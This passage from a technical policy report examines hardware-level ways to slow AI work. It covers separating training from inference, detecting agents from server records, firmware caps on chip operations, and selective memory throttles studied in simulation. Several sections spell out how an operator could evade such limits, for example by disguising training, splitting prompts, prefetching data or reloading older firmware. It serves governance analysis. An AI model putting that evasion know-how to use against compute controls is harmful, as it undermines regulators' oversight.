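A policy might treat training and inference differently, for instance by slowing deployed agents but not licensed training. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction difficult. In a common form, a language model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an optimizer changes the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it is agentic inference if the problem involves tools.

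The share of computation spent on generation can be large. Generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N weights, and training on it takes about 6N. If the model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, the share of operations spent on generation is

2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3).

Generation accounts for 25% of the arithmetic if the optimizer uses every attempt and 75% if it uses one in nine. Its share of the time is usually higher, because decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If generation ran at a tenth of the arithmetic rate of training, it would take up 77% of the time even if the optimizer used every attempt.

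A developer can put generation and weight updates on separate chips. The generating chips would then run no backward pass or optimizer update, so a detector on one of them would correctly report inference even though the chip was part of a training run. The main sign of training would be that new weights kept arriving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, among other methods, watching for changes to weights in memory, and estimates that this method could be ready in less than three years. But on a generating chip, an update might look like a provider loading a new version of its model. The report also considers number formats an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit precision.

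Training can also do without a backward pass. In one method, the program nudges all the weights in a random direction z by a small amount ε, measures the model's error L, and then does the same in the opposite direction. It estimates the slope as

g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

and changes the weights w by −ηgz, where η is a small step size. Both measurements are forward passes, like prefill. This is a counterexample to the claim by Rahman and Tajdari that a program without a backward pass is no longer training the model. It is probably a minor loophole for now. A single random direction gives a very noisy estimate of how to change billions of weights, so the method suits adjusting a finished model better than training a large one from scratch.

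### The argument from undecidability

One could try to answer the question with a theorem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, rather than how they are written.

No checker can always tell whether a program would ever start an AI agent. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any program P that has nothing to do with agents ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and starts an agent when P finishes, then check whether the new program would ever start an agent. Turing proved that this is impossible in general.

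The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a perfect checker that predicts the behaviour of every possible program. A limiter has an easier job because it observes a program that is already running, for a limited time, and can make some mistakes. Spam filters and virus scanners are useful despite the same limit, and Nvidia's limiter was able to recognise Ethash.

Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. A person might ask a chatbot for a command, run it by hand and paste the result back. An agent could make exactly the same sequence of model calls. Except for timing, the GPU would do identical work in both cases, so no detector on the chip could distinguish them.

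Statistics can express the general limit. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that agents and chats will produce any given set of readings. It is 0 when their readings follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. For any detector,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ D.

If batching reduced D to 0.1, a detector that caught half the agents would also flag at least 40% of the chats. Undecidability does not determine the size of D on real servers, which must be measured.

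### Where agents are visible

The software that serves a model has far more information than the chip. Yuan and colleagues traced calls to individual agents by placing a gateway in front of the model server and giving each agent its own API key, the password that a program uses to call a model. Zheng and colleagues could tell from the platform's records that automated activity, not a user request, had started 36% of tasks. Arya and colleagues could measure agency without reading any messages because Microsoft's records contained session labels and, for two of the services, a count of user turns.

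A company can also look for agents on its employees' computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests a rule that raises an alert when a process looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a command shell. The rule would miss agents that run in virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

Network traffic is another source of evidence, even when encrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) finds that an agent's tool use leaves distinctive patterns in the traffic between it and its user. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the resulting classifier, AgentPrint, identified which agent had produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Such classifiers need a monitoring point on the network and training data for each agent. They also intrude on privacy, since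 related methods can infer what a conversation is about.

How much a cloud provider can see depends on what it sells. A company that sells access to its own model can see every prompt, including any tool descriptions, while one that rents out bare GPUs normally cannot inspect its customers' code or data. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern inference, finds that commercial platforms already offer many useful controls, but that these cover less when the model runs locally or the operator does not cooperate.

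Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers of rented computing power classify workloads using data they already hold. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify them. Providers also record power and network traffic for each cluster, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Customers could disguise these readings by changing their programs, but this would probably make the programs slower. In interviews, six commercial providers said they often used such readings to understand their customers' workloads.

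Under the proposed process, the provider lists the hardware configurations large enough for advanced AI, collects labelled examples of work on each, and sets thresholds or trains a classifier. It then checks the identity of customers who want that hardware, asks what they intend to run, compares their answers with the classifier's output, and investigates unclear cases. The process was meant to find very large training runs. It sorts AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment, with no separate category for agents.

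The studies cited by Heim and colleagues reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers had run themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim's group thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also expected some customers to split up their work, as money launderers split up payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that apparently separate customers may be working for one actor.

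An American executive order of 2023 required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models, but Ansari notes that a new order revoked it in January 2025. He considers workload classification ready for use with cooperative customers, but not yet with those who try to evade it. The 2026 experiments by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp supplied some of the missing tests against disguise, but only for detecting training. A provider that wanted to limit agents would do better to use its serving records than to adapt those detectors.

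### The case for a signature on the chip

The best argument for further research is that agents differ from simple chats in several ways at once, with long contexts, short outputs, heavy cache reuse and small prefills. A detector could combine these signals even if each is ambiguous alone. Firmware could read them from counters for individual kernels, as *Wave* does for other kinds of inference, but with much less overhead. The detector would not need to track individual agents, because averages might be enough on a cluster that served only agents.

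There is also some evidence that GPU timing carries information about an agent's instructions. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found this in a laboratory, when requests ran one at a time and no other customer shared the GPU. Timing on busy commercial servers is much noisier.

Researchers could test this by running one model on one type of GPU and sending it four kinds of requests: ordinary chats, agent tasks, questions about long documents, and the agent tasks replayed as chats. The replay would send the same tokens in the same order, but with pauses taken from human conversations. The researchers would run each kind with 1, 8, 64 and 256 requests at a time, and then run mixtures of agent tasks and chats. They would record telemetry, power and kernel counters, and test each detector on models and agent software it had not been trained on.

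The replay is the most important control. If a detector separated agents from chats but also flagged the replay, it would have learned to recognise long, cached prompts, and its false-positive rate on the document questions would show how much harm that did. If it separated agents from the replay, it would be relying on timing, which an operator could alter by delaying or reordering calls. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with an operator who can change the batching, routing and cache settings, and measure how much the disguise slows the operator down. A signature would be useful for throttling if the detector still caught most agents at a false-positive rate of perhaps 0.1%, or if hiding them slowed the operator about as much as the throttle would.

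## What would a cap on all work achieve, and what would it cost?

A workload-agnostic cap slows all work, so it doesn't need to tell agents from chatbots, or AI from physics workloads. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware that stops a chip once it uses up an allowance. Petrie expects this to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between workloads.

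However, a cap on all work is hard to define, because caps on operations, clock speed and power slow different programs by very different amounts. Some of these caps hardly slow a chatbot at all.

### Counting, limiting and allowing bursts

A cap needs a counter and a limit. Petrie's design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits, because every AI chip can already keep track of them. His example allowance is 10^15 cycles. An A100 running at 1.41 GHz would use that up in

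10^15 / (1.41 × 10^9) ≈ 709,000 seconds, or about 8.2 days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar allowance, counted in floating-point operations.

An allowance limits the total amount of work a chip can do but not its pace. If a chip received Petrie's allowance every 33 days, it would average a quarter of full speed, but its owner could run it at full speed for the first eight days and then wait for the next allowance. Keeping the chip slow the whole time requires a rate limiter.

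In a common limiter design, credits arrive at a fixed pace and each unit of work uses one. Work waits when the credits run out. Unused credits accumulate up to a maximum, which allows short bursts at full speed. Ma and Forzani designed a limiter of this kind for data leaving the L2 cache. Their version stores only one credit, so it allows almost no bursts. It would add about 10,400 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) to an A100, which is negligible, and a new limit would take effect within one clock cycle.

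A limiter on arithmetic could use the same principle with a larger store. Take an A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Suppose the limiter releases 100 trillion credits per second and can store 100 trillion. If the store is full when a job starts, the chip runs at full speed until the credits run out, after

100 / (312 − 100) ≈ 0.47 seconds.

By then it has performed about 147 trillion operations, enough for a model with 8 billion weights to prefill a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The chip then drops to 100 trillion operations per second, or 32% of its peak, and needs one idle second to refill the store. In any period of T seconds it can perform at most

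100 + 100T trillion operations.

Over an hour, the burst adds less than 0.03% to the total, so it makes almost no difference to a training run or a busy server. Bursts do make the cap less restrictive for somebody who occasionally edits a photograph, and for a lightly used chatbot, which may be idle long enough between prompts to refill the store.

### What the chip counts

Kimpson and colleagues note that the A100's peak speed depends on the number format. The table compares the cap of 100 trillion operations per second with a clock cap at 25% of full speed. Rates are in trillions of operations per second.

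| Arithmetic on an A100 | Peak | With the operation cap | With the clock cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 19.5 | 19.5 (100%) | 4.9 (25%) |
| TF32 (shortened 32-bit), matrix units | 156 | 100 (64%) | 39 (25%) |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 312 | 100 (32%) | 78 (25%) |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 624 | 100 (16%) | 156 (25%) |

The operation cap never affects a simulation that uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because the chip cannot reach the limit with that arithmetic. It cuts 8-bit work, which is mostly AI, to 16% of its uncapped speed. The clock cap slows all four kinds of work equally. A regulator worried about harm to science might therefore prefer the operation cap, although it would still slow scientific programs that use the matrix units.

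A cap needs a precise rule for counting operations. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer units separately as targets for metering, and a counter that covered only floating-point operations would miss a model running on 8-bit integers. A designer could also weight each operation by its length in bits, as US export rules do when they rate chips. A limit of 1,600 trillion on the weighted count would hold both 16-bit and 8-bit work to 32% of peak without slowing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

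A cap on operations has a serious gap, however, because it would hardly slow decode for a single user. An A100 that reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second can generate at most 100 tokens per second from a model with 8 billion two-byte weights. This takes about 1.6 trillion useful operations per second, far below the cap. A hardware counter might record about 13 trillion, eight times as many, because the matrix units pad such small multiplications with extra columns, but that is still below the cap. The cap would begin to slow decode only when the server handled about 60 users at once.

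A clock cap has a similar gap if it covers only the core clock, which drives the arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested five models of about 4 billion weights on an H200. They lowered the core clock from 1,980 MHz to 780 MHz, 39% of its top speed, and left the memory at its normal speed. When the models generated about 1,000 tokens, they slowed by about 1% or less in almost every test. Prefill is much more sensitive to the core clock.

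Part of this slack came from the software. The GPU spent more than half its time waiting for the CPU to launch the next kernel, so slower kernels used time that would otherwise have been idle. A server that launched many kernels together would have less idle time. Generating long answers for many users was also more sensitive to clock speed. With at least 16 users and 16,000 tokens each, two of the models needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full speed.

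A deep enough cut in clock speed does slow decode. In the simulated chip of *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), memory limited decode at 600 MHz and above, but arithmetic limited it at 400 MHz and below. A cap could slow decode with a smaller cut if it also slowed the chip's other clocks. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, cutting only the memory clock to an eighth reduced decode speed by 68% and prefill speed by 60%. Cutting only the clock of the network that links the cores to the cache reduced decode speed by 59% and prefill speed by 87%. If every clock on the chip ran at a quarter of its normal speed, every kernel would take about four times as long, so the cap would slow all work almost equally.

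Power caps are the easiest to set, since nvidia-smi already offers them, but they usually have little effect on decode speed. In Ma and colleagues' tests with a single user and 1,000 output tokens, the H200 drew only 150 to 215 watts, so lowering its limit from 700 watts to 280 changed the speed by less than 2%. The limit mattered only for large batches with long answers, where it reduced speed by up to 44%. A power cap is also an imprecise way to limit computation, because the energy per operation varies widely.

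### A limit that an inspector can test

The main advantage of a cap is that it has no classifier to fool, since a training job disguised as inference still needs the operations or clock cycles that the cap limits. The maker also does not have to collect examples of new models or send out a retrained detector. A cap also avoids a feedback problem in which throttling changes the evidence a detector relies on, which could make the detector switch on and off.

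A cap is also easy to test. An inspector could run a known program, such as the multiplication of two square matrices with 16,384 rows each, which takes

2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion operations.

An unrestricted A100 could do this up to about 2,100 times a minute in 16-bit arithmetic. With the limiter described above, it could do so at most 693 times, including the initial burst, so a higher count would mean the cap had failed.

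A lower count would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the cap works for the program tested. The inspector would have to repeat the test for every number format and type of instruction. On Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card, the restriction on fused multiply-add left separate 32-bit multiplications and additions at full speed, which a test using only fused instructions would not have revealed. Still, a chip has far fewer instruction types than there are ways to disguise a program.

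Privacy is a third advantage. A cap works without inspecting what a program does, and a fixed cap does not have to report anything. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, a telephone chip promoted by the American government in the 1990s that had a back door for reading encrypted calls. Objections to surveillance, together with security flaws, kept it from wide use. A cap would avoid the surveillance objection, but anyone who could change the limit remotely could slow every customer's work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such central control is itself a target for attackers.

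### The cost to everyone else

A simulation limited by arithmetic would take four times as long under a clock cap of 25%. Most programs also spend time on the CPU, on disks or on networks, which the cap does not slow. If the cap affects a share s of a job's running time, the job takes

1 + 3s

times as long. A program that spends 60% of its time on the GPU would take 2.8 times as long. For some users this is only an expense, but a weather forecast that arrives several hours late may be useless.

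Disabling some of the chip's cores would be no less harmful to other work. When Ma and Forzani simulated this on an A100 with six ordinary GPU programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, nearly all slowed down along with prefill.

The total harm depends on how much accelerator time goes to work other than AI, and public figures for that share are hard to find. If it is 5%, capping clocks at 25% of their maximum would make the other users lose up to 3.75% of the fleet's capacity. On a university cluster that divides its time equally between AI and physics, the physicists would lose up to 37.5% of the cluster's capacity.

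O'Gara and colleagues are optimistic that rules for high-end data-centre AI chips need not affect many other activities. They cite an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. This is a good argument that a cap would spare phones and cars, but a much weaker one that it would spare scientists who use the same accelerators as AI companies.

Regulators could exempt gaming cards from the cap, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting them from monitoring. But the same group describes customers who bought large numbers of gaming cards for AI training, and cites 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt such cards for data centres. A deep cap on data-centre chips would make these conversions more profitable, so exempting gaming cards to protect gamers could weaken the cap.

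A deep clock cap would probably also waste electricity. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that prefill used the least energy at about 1 GHz on a GPU with a top speed of 1.41 GHz, so a moderate cap could save energy. A cap at 25% of top speed would hold that GPU to about 0.35 GHz, well below its most efficient range. Each job would then take longer, and the chip would draw its fixed power for all of that time.

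Operators can make up lost speed by adding chips, so without a limit on the number of chips, a cap raises the cost of computing more than it limits speed. The largest AI companies can probably afford the extra chips more easily than a climate laboratory can, so the cap might do the most harm to the users policymakers least want to slow.

### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If the computation needed for a result halves k times, a cap that began at a fraction c of full speed allows results at

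c × 2^k

times the original uncapped pace. For a 25% cap, two halvings are enough to cancel the effect. That would take two years if the requirement halved every year, and four years if it halved every two.

The benefit of switching to lower-precision arithmetic depends on what the cap measures. Under a clock cap, moving a model from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate available, so an A100 at a quarter of its clock speed can still perform 156 trillion operations per second, half of its uncapped 16-bit rate. The same change gains nothing under a cap that counts every operation equally.

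Changes in model design can also erode a cap. Ma and colleagues tested two models that replace most of their attention layers with layers that need fewer operations. On prompts of 32,000 tokens, these models used 35% to 44% less energy per token in prefill than the models with ordinary attention, in line with the reduction in operations. The models were similar in size but may not have been equally capable, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence of how fast a cap would erode.

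A percentage limit also becomes weaker as chips get faster. An H200 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Limited to 25%, it would perform 247 trillion, or 79% of the speed of an unrestricted A100. An absolute limit on operations avoids this, but it makes each new chip less attractive to buyers whose work has nothing to do with AI.

A regulator could lower the cap over time. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme for this in which a signed message sets the current allowance and the silicon enforces a maximum that no message can exceed. But a lower cap would harm other users more. After the compute AI needs has halved twice, keeping AI at a quarter of its original pace would require a clock cap of 6.25%, and a simulation limited by arithmetic would take 16 times as long. Scientists' algorithms may also improve, but there is no reason to expect them to do so at the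 same pace as AI's.

A detector-based limiter also slows AI by a fixed fraction, so it becomes less effective as AI becomes more efficient. But its maker could strengthen the throttle without slowing other users much, provided the detector rarely made mistakes.

### A cap and a detector with the same numbers

Suppose a clock cap limits all work to 25% of full speed, while a detector-based limiter holds only flagged work to that speed. Assume the detector has the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for training.

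Their false-positive rate applies to windows of time. If the limiter throttles each flagged window, an innocent job runs at an average speed of

1 − 0.0306 × 0.75 ≈ 0.977,

so it takes about 2% longer. If the mistakes instead fall on whole jobs, 3.06% of innocent jobs take four times as long and the rest lose nothing. Total running time then rises by about 9%, nearly all of it for a few unlucky users.

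| | Cap on all work | Detector-based limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of other work limited by arithmetic | 4 times as long | About 2% longer on average |
| Speed of undisguised training | 25% | About 26% |
| Speed of disguised training that the detector misses | 25% or less | 31% to 72% |

The last row uses the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Even the slowest disguised run kept 31% of its normal speed, so a disguise is worthwhile if it goes undetected. It gives no advantage under the cap, which applies to all work.

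If the detector catches the disguise some of the time, the result depends on how often. For a disguise that costs a share x of speed and a detector that catches it in a share d of windows, the remaining speed is

(1 − x) × (1 − 0.75d).

The disguise with the least overhead beats undisguised training if the detector catches it less than 86% of the time. For the disguise with the most overhead, that threshold falls to about 22%.

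These figures are for training. Neither team measured how much disguising inference would slow it down, and an operator might be able to hide it while keeping more than 72% of its speed. The false-positive rate for training also doesn't show how often a limiter on all AI would slow scientific software.

On these numbers, a detector is far better than a cap for other users but far easier to evade. The better choice may depend on what a data centre runs. If it runs almost nothing but language models, a cap does little harm to other work, and a detector makes evasion easier for hardly any benefit. The case for a detector is strongest on shared machines, but there an operator or tenant can also hide AI among many legitimate programs.

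### Protections that both designs need

A cap is useless if the chip's owner can load firmware without it. Signing the firmware does not prevent this, because an older signed version may have no cap. Nvidia's test driver of March 2021 similarly lacked much of the mining limiter. Petrie therefore proposes that the chip also store a minimum firmware version number that can only increase. If the maker discovers a flaw, it can release corrected firmware and raise the minimum, but chips that never receive the update stay vulnerable.

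Petrie cites Nvidia's documentation to argue that the H100 already has signature checks and protection against older firmware. He estimates that a first version of his cycle counter would take developers about three months to build, and a more robust one six. Ansari is more cautious about on-chip metering in general and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Both views are reasonable, because a firmware counter that works for cooperative owners is much easier to build than one that withstands attack.

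The counter must also be secure against an attacker who might interfere with the wires that carry its signal, or run work without triggering the comparison with the limit. Petrie suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree, with a penalty if they don't, such as losing the remaining allowance. He also suggests tying the check to operations that the chip must perform often. For a limit in operations per second, the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot speed up, because a faster clock would release credits too quickly. The limiter should also start with no stored credits, or an owner could get another burst by restarting the chip.

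A detector needs the same protection for more parts, including every reading, the program that processes the readings, and the classifier. A cap could depend on only one or two counters and a single number, so it would be easier to check and have fewer parts to attack.

Neither design is secure against an owner with a good laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are becoming cheaper. Makers could seal accelerators in enclosures that erase a key or disable the chip when opened, but much of this technology was developed for low-power devices such as smart cards, and an enclosure for an AI accelerator has to let out hundreds of watts of heat. Even a low rate of false alarms per chip could also repeatedly interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips.

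## Can a chip slow AI more than other work without recognising it?

A cap on all work slows a weather forecast as much as a chatbot. A limit on a particular resource, such as a smaller cache, also applies to every program, but it should barely slow those that depend little on that resource.

Nvidia's RTX 5090D and CMP 170HX permanently limit arithmetic in this way. Ma and Forzani, working at Princeton with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, looked instead for limits in the memory system that a chip could switch on and off.

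### Cutting one resource to an eighth

The Princeton group used Accel-Sim, a program that imitates a GPU one clock cycle at a time, configured to resemble an A100. They ran matrix multiplications with the shapes found in three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Their main results come from two multiplications. One is typical of prefill and handles 4,096 tokens together. The other is typical of decode and handles 128 tokens, one for each of 128 users.

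They cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level, or raised a delay in steps to eight times normal. The table shows the loss of speed at the most extreme setting.

| Resource | Prefill loses | Decode loses |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache capacity (fewer "ways") | 80% | 3% |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |
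| Main-memory delay | 12% | 36% |
| Main-memory bus width | 34% | 51% |

Ma and Forzani chose the first four for further work. They set aside cuts to clock speeds, which were effective but less selective.

### Why the phases react differently

A chip copes with slow memory by requesting data well before it needs it. The amount it must have on order at any moment is

data in flight = bandwidth × delay.

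For example, a chip that reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second with a delay of half a microsecond needs 0.8 megabytes in flight. If the delay rises to 2.5 microseconds and the amount in flight stays the same, the chip can read only 0.32 trillion bytes per second, a fifth as much. Decode needs a constant supply of new weights, so it slows almost in proportion, while prefill has enough arithmetic to keep the chip busy during the wait.

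Limiting cache capacity has the opposite effect. The L2 cache is divided into many small sets, and data from a given memory address can go into any of the slots, called ways, in one set. The simulated A100 has 16 ways in each set, and the limit stops the cache from putting new data into 14 of them. In prefill, many multiprocessors use the same blocks of a matrix. The smaller cache discards blocks before all the multiprocessors have read them, so the chip has to fetch them again from main memory. Decode hardly reuses its weights within a step, so the limit has little effect on it.

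Ma and Forzani also tried removing whole cache sets. Prefill lost 71% of its speed, but the speed did not fall steadily as they removed more sets, because reassigning the addresses overcrowded some of those that remained. They rejected this version as too unpredictable.

The limit on L2 replies is the credit-based rate limiter described in the previous section. It slows prefill because the cache then delivers data more slowly than the matrix units can use it.

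*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, proposes limiting how many times a program can access shared memory in each clock cycle, and includes a circuit design for the limit. Shared memory is a small, fast memory inside each multiprocessor. It has 32 banks that a program can normally use in the same cycle, and the strictest limit allows only four accesses. This slows prefill because the matrix units it uses draw their data from shared memory. The limit could slow some multiprocessors while others on the same chip ran normally, which would be useful if several programs shared the chip.

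### What the circuits would cost

Ma and Forzani estimate that, on an A100, the shared-memory limit would need no extra flip-flops, restricting the cache ways would need 5,120, and adding delay would need 10,680, about as many as the rate limiter.

The estimate for the delay circuit is probably too low. The circuit has one buffer for each of the cache's 40 banks, and each buffer holds one request while a counter runs down. If decode runs at a fifth of its normal speed and each request fetches 32 bytes, the longest delay the design allows (1,600 cycles, or 1.1 microseconds) would leave about 11,000 requests waiting at once, or roughly 280 per bank. All but one of these would queue behind the buffer, so the circuit would severely restrict bandwidth instead of just adding delay. That would slow prefill too, and the circuit would no longer be selective. A proper queue would need about 0.36 megabytes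 of storage, less than 1% of the A100's L2 cache, so the flaw is more in the estimate than in the idea.

All four limits take effect quickly. After the deepest cut, prefill settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles for shared memory and 5,000 to 7,000 for cache replies. Restricting the ways took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the disabled ways remains usable until the program moves on to other data. Ma and Forzani equate 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz with about 50 milliseconds, but the correct figure is

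80,000 / 1,410,000,000 ≈ 0.000057 seconds,

or 57 microseconds. Their throttle therefore reacts nearly 900 times faster than they claim.

### Using two limits together

If two limits act independently, their effects multiply. Two limits that each reduce speed to 50% would together reduce it to

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%.

Ma and Forzani tested pairs of limits, each set to give roughly half speed on its own. Most pairs slowed the chip less than this rule predicts, because one bottleneck partly hid the other. A few slowed it more. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more reads to main memory, so it did extra damage when main memory was also slower. In decode, lowering the memory clock and narrowing the memory bus together did more damage than expected, since both reduce the same bandwidth. (The paper's formula for these comparisons has its sign reversed if P stands for performance, as the text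 says. The explanations agree with the labels, so the mistake is probably in the formula.)

Slowing all inference would require two limits, because the most powerful single limits each leave either prefill or decode almost unaffected. If the cache-size and delay limits were both applied at full strength and acted independently, prefill and decode would each run at about 19% of normal speed (0.20 × 0.97).

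### Does AI slow down more than other programs?

The 80% and 3% figures are for two different phases of AI inference, so they are not evidence that either limit would spare programs unrelated to AI.

To measure the effect on other work, Ma and Forzani used the same six ordinary programs as in their simulations of disabled cores, all from CUDA Samples, Nvidia's collection of example programs. The three cache limits slowed all six much less than they slowed the targeted language-model kernel. The shared-memory limit slowed five of them much less than it slowed the kernel. The exception was FDTD3d, which updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from the values around it, a common technique in physics simulations.

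This evidence is encouraging but limited. The group ran example programs, which are written to demonstrate programming techniques, at their default settings. A real application may have a much larger data set and depend more on the cache. The group also applied the limits one at a time, so the test does not show how much other programs would slow down under the pair of limits needed to slow all inference.

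Some non-AI programs would certainly slow down too. A physics program that multiplied 16-bit matrices of the same size with the same kernel would lose the same 80%, because the chip would be doing identical work. Programs that follow links through a large graph spend much of their time waiting on memory, so extra delay might slow them. Double-precision simulations should be less affected. The A100's matrix units multiply 64-bit numbers at a sixteenth of their 16-bit rate, and each number is four times as long, so for blocks of the same dimensions they need only a quarter as many bytes per second. A limit on data supply would therefore have to be tighter to slow these simulations.

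The limits would not slow all AI equally either. Ma and Forzani combined the main kernels of each model and found much the same losses as before, but their decode tests used contexts averaging about 2,000 tokens. Attention, which reads the stored context, was far less sensitive to L2 delay than the other decode kernels, and it took up only a small part of the running time. In agents it can take up most of it. For Microsoft's research agent, the previous estimate was that 86% of memory reads would go to stored context if 32 users shared a server. If those reads took 86% of the time and the limit did not slow them at all, the fivefold slowdown of the rest would give

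1 / (0.86 + 0.14 × 5) ≈ 0.64.

Under the delay limit, the agent would keep up to 64% of its speed, compared with 20% for a short chat, so the limit could be weakest against the workloads that worry its designers most. Narrowing the main-memory bus would slow attention more directly, but it would also slow every other program that reads a lot of memory.

Ma and Forzani leave the decision about when to throttle to another system. If the limits were always on, the chip would need no detector, but programs like FDTD3d would always run slower. If a detector switched the limits on, its mistakes would matter less than with a clock cap, because a selective limit might hardly affect a wrongly flagged simulation.

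### Getting the speed back

Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot get around a physical limit. A capable model might rewrite its kernels, but they think this would gain little, because the kernels they tested already divide work into blocks and balance it across the chip. They did not check this by tuning kernels for a throttled chip, and their results suggest some ways around the limits.

An operator could evade the cache-size limit by splitting up prompts. When the group varied the number of tokens that a multiplication handles, the delay limit worked on small batches and the cache-size limit on large ones, with the crossover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. Serving software can already divide a 4,096-token prompt into 32 pieces of 128 tokens. The chip would then have to read the weights again for each piece. An A100 needs about 195 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units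 busy, and each piece supplies about 128, so prefill could run at up to

128 / 195 ≈ 66%

of peak speed. The cache-size limit would take away only about 3% of that. The same limit would hold the undivided prompt to about 20%.

Turning on the delay limit as well would close this loophole, because the small pieces behave like decode. This is a good reason to use the limits in pairs, even if a policy targets only prefill.

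An operator could also try to escape the delay limit by decoding for more than 1,000 users at once, but the extra memory needed would make this more expensive. With the 70-billion-weight model used earlier, 1,000 contexts of 2,000 tokens would take up about 655 gigabytes, not counting the weights. That is more than eight 80-gigabyte A100s can hold.

Requesting data earlier might be an easier solution. The A100's 108 multiprocessors each have up to 164 kilobytes of shared memory, or about 17.7 megabytes in total. In the example above, the chip had only 0.8 megabytes in flight. A kernel that used more of the shared memory for incoming weights might hide much of the extra delay, although the circuits that track requests would probably fill up before the memory did. Ma and Forzani expect their cache limits to work on newer Nvidia chips, whose units for copying large blocks of data still go through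 the L2 cache. But those units may also make it easier to request data early. The group could test this in the same simulator.

Other methods get more text from each read of the weights. AMD's *Optimizing ATOM and vLLM-ATOM for High-Interactivity Inference*, a guide for engineers, recommends merging small kernels, storing numbers in fewer bits, and multi-token prediction, in which a fast predictor guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Suppose it guesses four tokens and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. Each pass through the main model then yields an average of

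1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens.

If we ignore the time spent guessing, a single user whose decoding had slowed to a fifth of its original speed would recover to about 67% of that speed. An operator already using the method could not recover speed this way, so a throttle does more lasting harm to an efficient operator than to a careless one.

Model designers can also change what AI needs from a chip. AMD says MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model released in June 2026, uses a form of attention that reduces the computation per token to a twentieth of its predecessor's at a context of one million tokens. A chip may stay in use for years, so a limit aimed at the models that existed when the chip was designed may suit later ones badly.

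In one well-known case, developers adapted to a selective limit in practice. After the American export rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically its standard data-centre chips with slower connections to other chips. (The H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic.) Slow connections hinder training spread over many GPUs. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the Chinese company DeepSeek responded by programming the H800 at a lower level than Nvidia's usual CUDA tools and reserving 20 of its 132 multiprocessors for communication between chips. DeepSeek therefore gave up about 15% of the chip's multiprocessors to make the slower connections tolerable, a small loss compared with the slowdowns in the Princeton simulations.

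If software cannot recover enough speed, an operator can fall back on a smaller model, which Ma and Forzani count as a success. But small models improve, so a throttled chip will be able to run more capable models over the years.

### Putting the limit in the specification

A regulator could also require makers to build chips with a permanent imbalance. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied how well chips that comply with American export limits could run language models. Their best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27% faster at decode. This difference makes sense because limits on peak arithmetic leave designers free to improve parts of the chip that matter more to decode.

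Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export to China, is a commercial example. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's 989 trillion, but reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion. It should therefore be much slower than an H100 at prefill and training, but up to 19% faster at decoding for a single user.

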